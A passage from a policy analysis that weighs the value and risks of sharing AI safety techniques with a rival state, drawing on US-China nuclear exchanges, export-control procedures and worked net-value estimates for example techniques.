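Ding's explanation fits Russia well. American and Soviet weapons scientists measured each other's nuclear tests together in 1988, and their laboratories began cooperating directly in 1992, before the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in 1994. But with four cases that all have the same sender, we can't separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. In the 1990s Russia was weak and unusually friendly, and Americans feared chaos there more than Russian strength. Chinese and American weapons scientists knew each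 other well by then too, yet Washington still refused to discuss locks.

American officials also worried that locks might encourage a rival to keep its weapons ready for use. A state that distrusts its own officers can store its warheads away from its missiles, which makes unauthorised use difficult but slows any launch. Pakistan was thought to keep its weapons in separate parts. With locks, it might have assembled them and placed them with military units, exposing more weapons to theft, accidents and hasty decisions in a crisis. Like other kinds of risk compensation, this danger lowers s in the net-value formula.

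Clear cases of locks having this effect are hard to find. The Soviet Union later kept many missiles ready to fire, but fear of an American first strike gave it reason to do so with or without locks. China is widely believed to have stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles for decades, including years when it may already have had locks.

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

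*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is one of the fullest accounts of contact between American and Chinese weapons scientists. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and arranged some of the exchanges himself. His judgements need more checking than the dates he gives, because he is defending a programme he helped build and a laboratory that politicians accused of losing secrets.

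The exchanges grew out of basic science. A Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos in July 1978, and one of its members, the physicist Yang Fujia, became the go-between for the two weapons programmes. In the early 1980s Yang arranged for Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew's hosts asked for help with PALs. When he passed on the request, officials at the US Department of Energy said the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. This argument was weaker for China than for Pakistan, because the treaty's ban on assistance applies to states it doesn't recognise as nuclear powers, and it recognises China. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

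By the time China asked, the idea of a coded lock (PAL) had been public for about 20 years, so Chinese designers evidently wanted more than the idea. They may have got technical help from Russia. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began to cooperate in 1992, and in 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Department of Energy that Russia might have helped China with PALs. If Russia supplied the locks soon after 1992, American help in the early 1980s could have given China about ten more years with them, while the same help in 1992 might have made almost no difference. Nobody has confirmed the Russian help, so this estimate is a rough guess.

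The United States was more willing to help China guard and track its nuclear material. From 1984 it trained Chinese scientists to measure and account for the material, and by July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. They later laid the foundation for China's own accounting system.

In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited China's main weapons laboratory at Mianyang. Earlier contacts had led them to believe that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and that it depended on careful handling to prevent accidents. The warheads apparently lacked both one-point safety and insensitive explosives. The Chinese scientists said they wanted to work on warhead safety with the Americans. They were open about a good deal but didn't mention that China was testing an advanced warhead design at Lop Nur that same week.

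The State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material, and Washington didn't approve cooperation on warhead safety. Six American agencies oversaw the programme. Its most important event was a week-long demonstration of how to guard nuclear material, held in Beijing in June 1998, almost four years after the State Department approved the programme.

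### How the exchanges ended

In January 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox completed a classified report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. In May the Select Committee released a public version, known as the Cox Report, under the title *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China*. It accused China of stealing designs for America's most advanced nuclear warheads. It also listed "extensive interactions" with scientists from the weapons laboratories among the ways China had acquired secrets.

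*The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University critique of the Cox Report by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), found no evidence that the official exchanges had helped China's weapons programme. It describes a small exchange programme, with two people at each of three American laboratories. Officials approved every topic in advance, and counterintelligence staff watched throughout. Marco Di Capua, who wrote this part of the critique, worked on Chinese affairs at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and so had an interest in defending the programme. But the critics could cite a record of approved topics, while the Cox Report published no example of a secret passing through the programme. Panofsky also objected, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, that the Cox Report had not tried to weigh the benefits of scientific contact against the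 alleged losses.

China suspended the exchanges in February 1999 and later ended them. When both sides explored a restart in 2004, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The official responsible for America's weapons laboratories got others in the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The two weapons complexes never resumed the programme.

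Cooperation with China's civilian institutes did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker recalls that his Chinese colleagues at first considered nuclear terrorism a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. The Americans mainly gave them a reason to act, which probably made the work happen sooner even where Chinese engineers already knew how to do it.

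The effect of this help on security at China's weapons sites is less clear. Hecker believes the civilian institute passed on its methods and that security improved greatly at all Chinese nuclear sites. But he also says the Americans don't know how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

China's weapons laboratories kept working with Russia's. Judging from Russian publications, they worked mostly on science relevant to nuclear weapons and much less on security, safety or terrorism, the subjects the Americans had wanted to pursue. So in 1999 China had another source of help with weapons science, but largely lacked one for safety and security.

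### How much did espionage speed up China's programme?

China also acquired American weapons secrets by spying, separately from the official exchanges. The dispute over this spying led to a rare public attempt to judge how much outside information had sped up a rival's programme.

The Select Committee said China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, a small warhead carried on submarines. It concluded that the thefts let China develop and test modern weapons sooner than it otherwise could have. Without the stolen information, the committee said, China would have found it "virtually impossible" to make and successfully test small warheads before it promised in 1996 to stop nuclear testing. Small warheads matter because China could put them on mobile missiles, which are harder to find and destroy than missiles in fixed silos.

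The committee's main public evidence was a secret Chinese document with information on the W-88 and other warheads, which a Chinese man gave to the CIA in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence was directing him, but its analysts still judged that the document contained genuine American design information. The document was evidence that China had the information, but didn't show how much time the information had saved.

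American intelligence agencies made their own assessment with help from weapons designers, and a panel of outside experts led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it and agreed with it. The public findings, in the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), are more cautious than the Cox Report. The agencies concluded that stolen information "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by helping it to concentrate on promising approaches and avoid poor ones. China had also learned from publications, conferences, leaks, declassified material, foreign scientists and its own research, and the agencies concluded that nobody could determine how much each had contributed. By April 1999 China's spying hadn't led to any apparent modernisation of its deployed strategic forces. According to Hecker, the Jeremiah panel also thought China was more likely to have used the information in designing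 its own warheads than to have copied American ones.

Avoiding poor approaches can save a lot of time, even if a spy never obtains a blueprint. Suppose a laboratory has five plausible designs, only one of which works, and needs a year to try each. If it tries them in random order, it will take three years on average to find the right one. A hint about which design to try cuts this to one year. The laboratory still has to do the engineering, and the result is its own design. The time saved is hard to measure afterwards, because the laboratory might have picked the right design first by luck.

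Johnston and colleagues argued that the Cox Report claimed spying had saved China years of effort without saying how much China had learned on its own or from public sources. They also pointed out that Americans had designed the W-88 by the late 1970s, so any stolen information about it was already old. They thought it extremely unlikely that China could field a new generation of warheads from stolen information without testing them. But they accepted that some of the report's evidence might still be classified.

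The test ban could make the stolen information more valuable than the time it saved. China signed the ban in September 1996, and Hecker thinks that without new tests China will find it hard, if not impossible, to field warheads much more sophisticated than those it tested in the 1990s. Suppose spying let China have a small warhead ready to test in 1995 instead of 1998. Without the theft, China might never have had a reliable small warhead, so the gain would last as long as the ban did, rather than three years. Counting only the months gained assumes that the recipient would eventually have caught up, and a deadline like the test ban can make that assumption false.

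However, China had some control over the deadline. In 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that China would sign the test ban, but only after a few more tests. If China's weapons designers had needed another two years, it might have signed two years later.

President Bill Clinton also made a counterfactual claim, but in favour of contact. The Congressional Research Service (2000) quotes him as saying that China had only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat in 15 years, partly "because of our engagement". The intelligence assessment found no new deployments resulting from the spying, which supports part of his claim, but it doesn't attribute this to engagement. China might have kept its arsenal small for its own reasons.

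### Could China have done it alone?

Hecker argues that the American belief in a grand theft "underestimates China's capacity for independent innovation". China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, several years after the Soviet Union stopped helping it, and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. Since 1999 it has rebuilt its weapons laboratory without American partners, and Hecker now considers the laboratory competitive with America's in most technologies for maintaining warheads without tests. These achievements suggest that China's chance of finding a technique by itself, r, was higher than the Select Committee implied.

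However, China also hired scientists who had trained in the West, followed published American research and worked with Russia. Its progress is therefore better evidence that it could manage without the American weapons laboratories than that it could manage without outside knowledge. Even with strong scientists, China could still have gained a lot from spying, because a capable programme can make better use of a stolen hint.

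Hecker thinks China was less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer models against the results. He says specific information soon becomes outdated, but knowledge of how to do research can last. If the methods mattered most, a visit in which nobody revealed a secret could have helped China's weapons programme more than a stolen document, which complicates his defence of the exchanges. But many Chinese students were learning the same methods at American universities, so the few scientists in the exchanges probably added little.

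In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the Jeremiah panel urged a separate assessment of American contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons scientists. It warned against letting concern about secrets sacrifice the value of those contacts for weapons safety and control. It also wrote that American research had generally kept the country ahead of those using its stolen information, but that cuts in research had made such losses more serious. The same transfer can therefore do more harm if the sender's own progress slows.

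### Help with rockets

American companies also helped China find out why its rockets had failed. This help was separate from the laboratory exchanges and did not involve espionage. It may be a closer parallel to AI safety training than a lock is. Chinese rockets carrying satellites made by Hughes failed in 1992 and 1995, and one carrying a satellite made by Loral failed in 1996. After the 1996 accident, Chinese engineers blamed one fault in the rocket's guidance unit, but some of the flight data didn't fit. A review committee chaired by a Loral employee suggested another fault, which the engineers then confirmed and corrected.

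The Select Committee said China almost certainly wouldn't have made the improvements so soon without American help. It also thought the changes could make Chinese missiles more reliable. Johnston and colleagues replied that it was unclear when or whether Chinese engineers would have found the problems themselves. They doubted the corrections would suit missiles, which fly under different conditions. Hughes and Loral later paid fines of $32 million and $14 million over the export of missile technology.

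After the first Hughes failure, China denied that its rocket was to blame, and it corrected the covering that protects the satellite only after a similar failure. Without the American engineers, China might have learned more only after another crash, so their help may have spared it some failed launches as well as some months of work. The critics thought China might gain more from seeing how Western engineers investigated a fault than from the specific corrections. Similarly, a company that taught a rival's AI lab how to investigate why a model had deceived its users might also help the lab find ordinary defects.

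### What carries over to AI

A lock doesn't increase a bomb's yield, so in the net-value formula, c, the harm of a month of capability, is close to zero for the lock itself. Whether the rival would soon have had a lock anyway therefore hardly affects the harm, though it affects the benefit a good deal. The sender can concentrate on readiness and on any design secrets it would have to reveal. RLHF, however, also makes a model more useful, so the sender has to estimate how many months the rival would gain in both safety and capability.

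Controls on who can copy or run a model, such as requiring two employees to approve any access to its parameters, are the AI measures most like PALs. Work on warhead design is more like RLHF. China used its nuclear tests in the 1990s to develop lighter, smaller and safer warheads, and an American engineer could hardly have advised on one of these aims without discussing the others.

Secrecy may be less of an obstacle for AI than it was for the later PALs. Engineers couldn't fit one of those locks without discussing the warhead around it, but American and Chinese engineers could practise a safety method together on an open-weight model that neither country needs to hide. Each side could then apply the method to its own private models. This wouldn't work for every method, since some behave differently on the largest models.

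The fear of back doors applies to AI almost unchanged. Researchers can't yet reliably tell whether a trained network contains hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. A Chinese lab might therefore refuse a finished American filter but accept instructions for training one. It would then need more time to absorb the technology, as Pakistan did when it developed its own locks.

AI also moves much faster than nuclear weapons did. The American and Chinese laboratories took 47 months to go from State Department approval to their main demonstration. Methods for guarding plutonium stay useful for decades, so the delay removed only part of the benefit. On that schedule, an AI technique that stayed useful for 24 months would have become obsolete almost two years before the demonstration. Governments that want to share AI techniques would have to agree in advance on what their engineers may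 discuss, or share only methods that last.

The exchanges also taught the Americans more about how China's weapons laboratories worked, which they had known little about before the visits of the 1990s. When contact stopped, they lost one of their few sources of information about the programme. Engineers who work with a rival's AI lab could likewise learn which methods it has mastered and which it is still looking for, although the lab could withhold information, as China did about its October 1994 test.

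## How can the value be estimated for a particular technique?

American officials have long had to decide whether a rival could get something without American help. A Cold War export procedure and a 1982 report on scientific secrecy each provide a checklist for answering this question. Neither checklist covers how many months a transfer would save, but both are useful starting points for an estimate.

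### The foreign availability procedure

In 1977 Congress told the government not to control exports that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless the President decided that national security required it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this *foreign availability*, and its procedure is still in the export regulations, as Part 768. An item must meet four criteria in BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*:

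- It is available in fact, meaning that the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- It comes from a source outside US jurisdiction.
- The supply is large enough to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China, that means enough to meet its military needs.
- Its quality is comparable in function, technological approach, performance and service life.

A company or trade association can submit evidence of foreign availability, such as foreign catalogues, manuals, photographs and eyewitness statements. BIS then gathers more from other agencies and industry. BIS's *Evidence of Foreign Availability* warns that a single example is usually not enough. The Commerce Secretary has four months to decide on the claim. If the item qualifies, the government drops the national security control unless the President overrides the finding. A President who does so must negotiate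 with the supplying countries to end the availability.

In July 2014 the trade association SEMI told BIS that China already made plasma etching machines, which cut circuit patterns into chips, as good as the American ones under export controls. In China, BIS officials visited a manufacturer of such machines and a chip factory that used a Chinese-made one. In February 2015 the Under Secretary found that the control had become ineffective, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2015). A few months later BIS made the machines, and the technology for building them, eligible for a licence exception.

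The procedure worked less well in the 1980s. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Export Controls* (1988) that Commerce had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and finished nine, which took 16 months on average. Only two of the nine led the government to lift a control. Evidence was hard to get, and Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding that the Defense Department disputed. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that a product was available abroad but had never disputed a finding that it wasn't. Such one-sided objections bias the estimates toward finding that products are unavailable abroad.

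Part 768 has further limits as a guide to AI research. It covers only items the rival can get now, so a technique that the rival will probably have next month doesn't qualify. The quantity test suits machines better than knowledge, because a lab can copy knowledge as often as it likes. But the quality test is worth keeping, because a rival with a crude version of a technique may still gain from a better one. The rule against approving many small licences that together would defeat the control is also worth keeping, because disclosures that look harmless individually can be dangerous together.

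### The Corson report

In the early 1980s some American officials wanted tighter controls on university research because they feared that the Soviet Union was using it for military purposes. The US National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) was the work of a panel chaired by the physicist Dale Corson. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. It recommended no restriction on university research unless the technology met all of these criteria:

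1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

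For the few "gray areas" that met all four criteria but didn't warrant classification, the panel suggested limited measures. The government could bar certain foreign nationals from working on a project it funded, or ask for 60 days to comment on a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel worried most about the know-how a visitor gains by working on a project for a long time.

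The Federation of American Scientists (2012) credits Corson with an influential role in the debate over scientific secrecy. Corson's panel had argued for "security by accomplishment", meaning that the country would be safer staying ahead in science than keeping more secrets. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan adopted a simpler policy of leaving fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and classifying research where the government needed control.

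The two tests put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Under Part 768, an exporter has to show that the rival can get the item elsewhere, and the control stays if the evidence is inconclusive. The Corson panel favored openness by default and wanted a restriction only if the government could show that all four criteria applied. When nobody knows whether a Chinese lab has a technique, an official can reach either answer by choosing the test, though an estimate with a stated range makes that choice harder to hide.

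### Seven things to estimate

The formula for months gained uses the recipient's monthly chance of finding the technique (r), the time the recipient needs to absorb it (a), the time until someone else publishes it (p) and its useful life (H). A sender can estimate these numbers in seven steps.

1. *What exactly would pass?* The sender should list the files, data and people involved, and how long the engineers would talk. A common error is to assess "RLHF" or "interpretability" as a whole, when the proposal is to send one paper or to lend three engineers for a month.

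2. *What is already public?* Papers and released code are the obvious evidence, but the sender can also run a test. It can give the public material to competent engineers who haven't seen the internal version, and record how far they get and how long they take. Without such a test, officials may mistake a paper for a working method.

3. *Have the recipient's labs shown the technique, or something close?* The evidence includes their technical reports, the behaviour of their models, their recruitment and what their researchers say at conferences. It is easy to assume that a rival that says nothing knows nothing, although American labs also keep their best methods quiet. The opposite error is to credit a lab with a method when it has only copied another model's answers by distillation.

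4. *When would the recipient get it without the transfer?* Officials can look at how long similar techniques took to spread, then ask several forecasters for probabilities by month. The usual error is to use the time a competitor took to copy something after publication. For GPT-3, the figures from Rethink Priorities were 23 months for a deliberate copy and about six for independent discovery. The forecasters should also consider what the rival would do if refused. The National Academies warned that as American channels closed, third countries might become much more attractive targets.

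5. *How long would absorption take?* The best evidence is how long it took another team at home to get the method working from the same package. The team that invented it is a poor guide because its members already have the tacit knowledge. The sender should also check that the recipient has enough chips.

6. *When would the safety use begin?* Officials can check whether the recipient runs similar tests before its releases, whether a test has ever delayed one, and whether a regulator requires it. They often assume that the safety use starts on the day the technique works. It may start much later or never, so this step also needs a probability.

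7. *Who else would receive it?* The recipient's record of publishing papers and releasing open-weight models shows how far the technique might spread. Officials tend to count only the lab named in the agreement, and to forget its partners and anyone who downloads its models.

The people making these estimates should write down a low, a middle and a high figure for each input before they calculate the result, so that they are not tempted to adjust the inputs until the answer suits the policy.

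### Four techniques

The following cases apply these steps to a leading Chinese lab. The inputs are judgements made for illustration, and an official with better information should replace them. In the formula below, q is the chance that the recipient uses the technique for safety, and u is the chance that it also gets a capability benefit:

net value = q × G(safety use) − (c/s) × u × G(capability use)

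The result is in *safety months*, so +3 means the transfer does as much good as three months of using the technique for safety. c/s is the harm of a month of capability relative to the benefit of a month of safety. A safety month from one technique may be worth more than one from another, so the results are better for judging each transfer on its own than for ranking transfers.

Suppose an American lab offers to explain direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to RLHF for training models on people's preferences. The paper and code are public, and Chinese labs have strong post-training teams, so the middle estimate is a gain of zero months in both safety and capability.

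In a bad case, the recipient has never tried the method, and the explanation brings both uses forward by a month. If c/s is 1 and the chance of safety use is 50%, the net value is −0.5. In a good case, the lab already uses the method in its products, and the engineers bring a safety use forward by three months. If the chance of adoption is 80%, the net value is +2.4.

The estimate depends most on what else the sender shares with the technique. Suppose the method is already public, but the sender adds a large unpublished set of preference judgements that the recipient would need six months to collect and can put to use in one. Both uses then start five months earlier, and under the bad case's assumptions the net value falls to −2.5.

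**An interpretability tool that might inspire a more efficient architecture.** RAND says that interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient designs "in a few cases", but doesn't name them. The clearest documented case that fits this description began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic. It studied "induction heads", small parts of a language model that continue patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, induction heads make the model predict B. The paper presented this kind of work as a possible way to deal with safety problems.

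Other researchers used the finding to look for a replacement for *attention* that needs less computing. Attention is the part of a standard language model that compares each word with the others, and its work roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, used small recall and pattern-completion tasks, "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to find which properties of attention the less demanding designs lacked. They then built those properties into a new component, Hyena. In a model with 335 million parameters, Hyena matched the standard design with 20% less computing for training. On very long texts, it ran 100 times as fast as optimised attention.

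This supports RAND's point, but it is weak evidence of a large spillover. The models were tiny by current standards, and in later tests Hyena failed at a recall task that standard models could do. Researchers had also used small artificial tasks to compare designs before anyone studied induction heads, so interpretability deserves only part of the credit. Since the Anthropic paper was public, nobody needed a private transfer to build on it.

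Suppose the recipient of a new, unpublished tool would otherwise need 20 months on average to develop something similar (r = 0.05). Suppose also that the recipient needs three months to absorb the tool, that someone will publish an equivalent in a year, and that the tool stays useful for two years. The transfer then gains 7.8 months of safety use. For the capability use, assume a 5% chance that the tool leads to a better architecture, and nine months to turn the idea into a working design. That is about the time between the online release of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* in March 2022 and the December 2022 paper on H3, the design that Hyena built on. If the tool does lead to a better architecture, the gain is 5.8 months.

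A better architecture could help every later model, so let c/s be 3. With a 50% chance of safety use, the net value is +3.0. It falls to −1.9 if the chances of safety use and of a better architecture are both 20%, and rises to +6.0 if they are 80% and 1% respectively. With safety use at 50%, the net value turns negative when the chance of a better architecture rises above about 22%. Nobody has counted how many interpretability results led to better designs, but "a few cases" in a field with many papers suggests a much lower chance for a typical tool. The chance would be higher for a tool made to show why a model wastes computing power.

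**A test set for dangerous cyber or biological capabilities.** Suppose the test set consists of hard, automatically scored cyber tasks. Chinese institutes already build such tests, so suppose the recipient would need ten months on average to produce an equally good set (r = 0.1). Suppose also that the recipient needs one month to get the tasks running, that nobody publishes them, and that after a year models are too good for the test to be informative. The gain is then 6.0 months.

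If the sender hands over the tasks themselves, the lab can train on them. If it does, and there is a 60% chance that it also uses them to decide what is safe to release, the net value is −2.4 when c/s is 1. The net value falls to −8.5 when c/s is 2 and rises to +1.8 when c/s is 0.3, which is plausible for a lab that already has thousands of similar training tasks.

The sender could instead explain how to design and score the tasks while keeping the tasks secret. The recipient then needs three months to write its own, which cuts the gain to 4.4 months. If the chance of a capability benefit also falls to 10%, the net value is +2.2. It is −0.9 under less favourable assumptions (a 30% chance of safety use and a 50% chance of a capability benefit) and +3.7 under more favourable ones (90% and 5%). Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends mainly on whether the sender hands over the tasks.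 The date by which the recipient would have had its own test affects the size of the net value but not its sign, because an earlier or later date scales the safety and capability benefits together.

Even a test's instructions can reveal how to make a model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step", which is also useful in evaluations, greatly improved its performance on many tasks. They also mention early work on secure environments in which one side can test a model without seeing the other's test data. Such environments would allow a Chinese model to be tested on American tasks while keeping both private.

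The estimate for a biological test needs an extra entry for sensitive knowledge, since a good answer key may explain how to fix a failed step in making a pathogen. A large state probably has scientists who already know this, but the recipient's commercial lab and the people who download its models may not. Who else would receive the material therefore matters more here than the rival state's gain.

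In this example, an American lab finds an unpublished post-training method that rewards a model for sound reasoning steps, which makes the model more honest about its mistakes and better at mathematics. The nearest historical guide is the Rethink Priorities estimate of six months for GPT-3, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. A constant monthly chance of discovery with an average of six months fits the top of that range well, since it gives a 5% chance that discovery takes longer than 18 months. The estimate was for whichever developer came first, so this example assumes an average of eight months for one particular lab (r = 0.125). With one month for absorption, a useful life of 18 months and no publication, the gain is 6.2 months.

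The recipient will almost certainly adopt the method because it improves the product, and the method also makes the product more honest. The chance of safety use is therefore unusually high, say 90%. But the capability benefit is certain, and reasoning is useful for nearly everything, so let c/s be 2. The net value is then −6.8.

Better information about the recipient's speed wouldn't change this conclusion, since the net value would be −3.4 if the lab needed only four months on average to find the method and −10.8 if it needed 16. The transfer becomes worthwhile only if c/s is below 0.9, which could happen if dishonest models have become a serious danger and the gain in reasoning is small. At a c/s of 0.5, the net value is +2.5. The sender should also check whether the recipient could keep the gain in reasoning and drop the honesty. If that lowered the chance of safety use to 30%, the net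 value would be −10.6.

| Transfer | Expected safety months | Expected capability months | c/s | Net value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published preference method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 to +2.4 |
| Interpretability tool | 3.9 | 0.3 | 3 | +3.0 | −1.9 to +6.0 |
| Cyber tests with the tasks | 3.6 | 6.0 | 1 | −2.4 | −8.5 to +1.8 |
| Cyber tests without the tasks | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1 | +2.2 | −0.9 to +3.7 |
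| Honesty and reasoning method | 5.6 | 6.2 | 2 | −6.8 | −10.8 to +2.5 |

Every range includes zero, so a reasonable change in the assumptions could change any of these verdicts. For the cyber tests and the honesty method, officials would learn more from studying what the recipient would do with the material than from refining the estimate of when it would have had the material anyway.

### Comparison with ratings by research area

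Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research for the risks of cooperating with a rival.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
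| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Only the column on advancing the rival measures roughly the same thing as capability months. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left the benefits of each area out of their ratings. The ratings also don't cover preference training or interpretability, so three of the four worked cases have no rating to compare with.

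The "minimal/moderate" rating for evaluations fits a test whose tasks stay secret better than one whose tasks the recipient can train on. Bucknall and colleagues note that a measure of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to build it. But a rating for a whole area has to average over both kinds of test, and the worked case suggests that the difference between them can decide whether to share at all.

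Protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, get the lowest risk ratings because they record what all sides already know. In the formula, the recipient gains no capability months and no safety months from the knowledge itself, so any benefit has to come from earlier or wider adoption. The risk rating doesn't measure that benefit. A joint standard that makes companies report accidents a year sooner could be worth a lot, while one that describes what they already do is worth almost nothing.

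Verification methods let one side check another's claims, for example about how much computing power it used for a training run. Bucknall and colleagues rate the capability risk as minimal because the two sides can limit the checks to properties they both know about. The months-gained estimate of the harm is similarly low, but the estimate of the benefit is probably too low. If two states need a verification method before they can sign an agreement, each benefits from the other having it, and the value includes the agreement as well as safer AI in the recipient's labs.

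The two approaches differ most on infrastructure. A free testing tool such as Inspect gives the recipient nothing it couldn't download. A shared computing cluster would give a Chinese lab computing power that export controls deny it and that it might otherwise wait years to get. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a rival could hardly use a shared cluster for a major advance without its partners noticing. That helps only if the partners can see what each job does and are willing to cut the rival off. For a recipient short of chips, a rating of "minimal/moderate" looks too low for a cluster and too high for the tool.

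*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic, stating that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". This is reasonable for priorities and for results that will soon be public. But its list of urgent work includes harder tests of offensive cyber abilities, and experiments in which researchers retrain open models to see how much harm they could do. Sharing the tasks or the retraining recipe from such work could give a rival a large advantage, though sharing only the conclusions may give it little.

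### Checking the estimates afterwards

Officials can test their judgement by recording forecasts before they decide on a transfer. A useful forecast specifies a lab, a technique, a standard of quality and a date. For example, an official might write, "There is a 40% chance that this lab will show a method at least this good by 1 June." The forecast should also specify what will count as showing the method, such as a technical report or a released model that passes a given test.

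When the date comes, officials can score the forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 40% forecast scores 0.36 if the lab has shown the method and 0.16 if it hasn't. One score means little, but with a few dozen forecasts, officials could see whether an agency's are consistently too early or too late. In the 1980s, a record like this might have shown whether Commerce or Defense had better judgement about foreign products.

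If the sender transfers a technique, nobody can observe when the rival would have found it without the transfer. Officials can therefore check their forecasts only for techniques they withheld. Suppose they withheld ten techniques and followed each until the rival showed it had the technique or the review ended. If the rival showed it had six of them, and the waiting times for all ten add up to 90 months, the estimated monthly rate of discovery is 6/90, or about 0.07. The total includes the waiting times for the other four because leaving them out would make the rival look faster than it is. With only six discoveries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.15.

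Such a record has two biases. A rival lab may use a technique for months before revealing it, or may never reveal it, so the observed dates make the rival look slower than it is. Officials are also likely to withhold the techniques they consider most valuable, which may be harder or easier to find than the ones they share. If officials have no real preference among several proposals, they could choose at random which ones to share and then compare the two groups.

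A comparison group can help even without a lottery. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms access to a frontier model while its terms barred Chinese firms. Within six months, the firms with access had more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. A government could similarly compare how fast a recipient progressed, before and after the transfer, on the technique it received and on related techniques it didn't.

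The comparison would still need care because Anthropic didn't choose the American firms at random, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Disclosures inform attackers as well as defenders, so the number of flaws found is an incomplete measure of security. For a safety technique, officials would have to measure changes in both the safety and the capability of the recipient's models. They should choose both measures before the transfer, before they know which result will support their decision.
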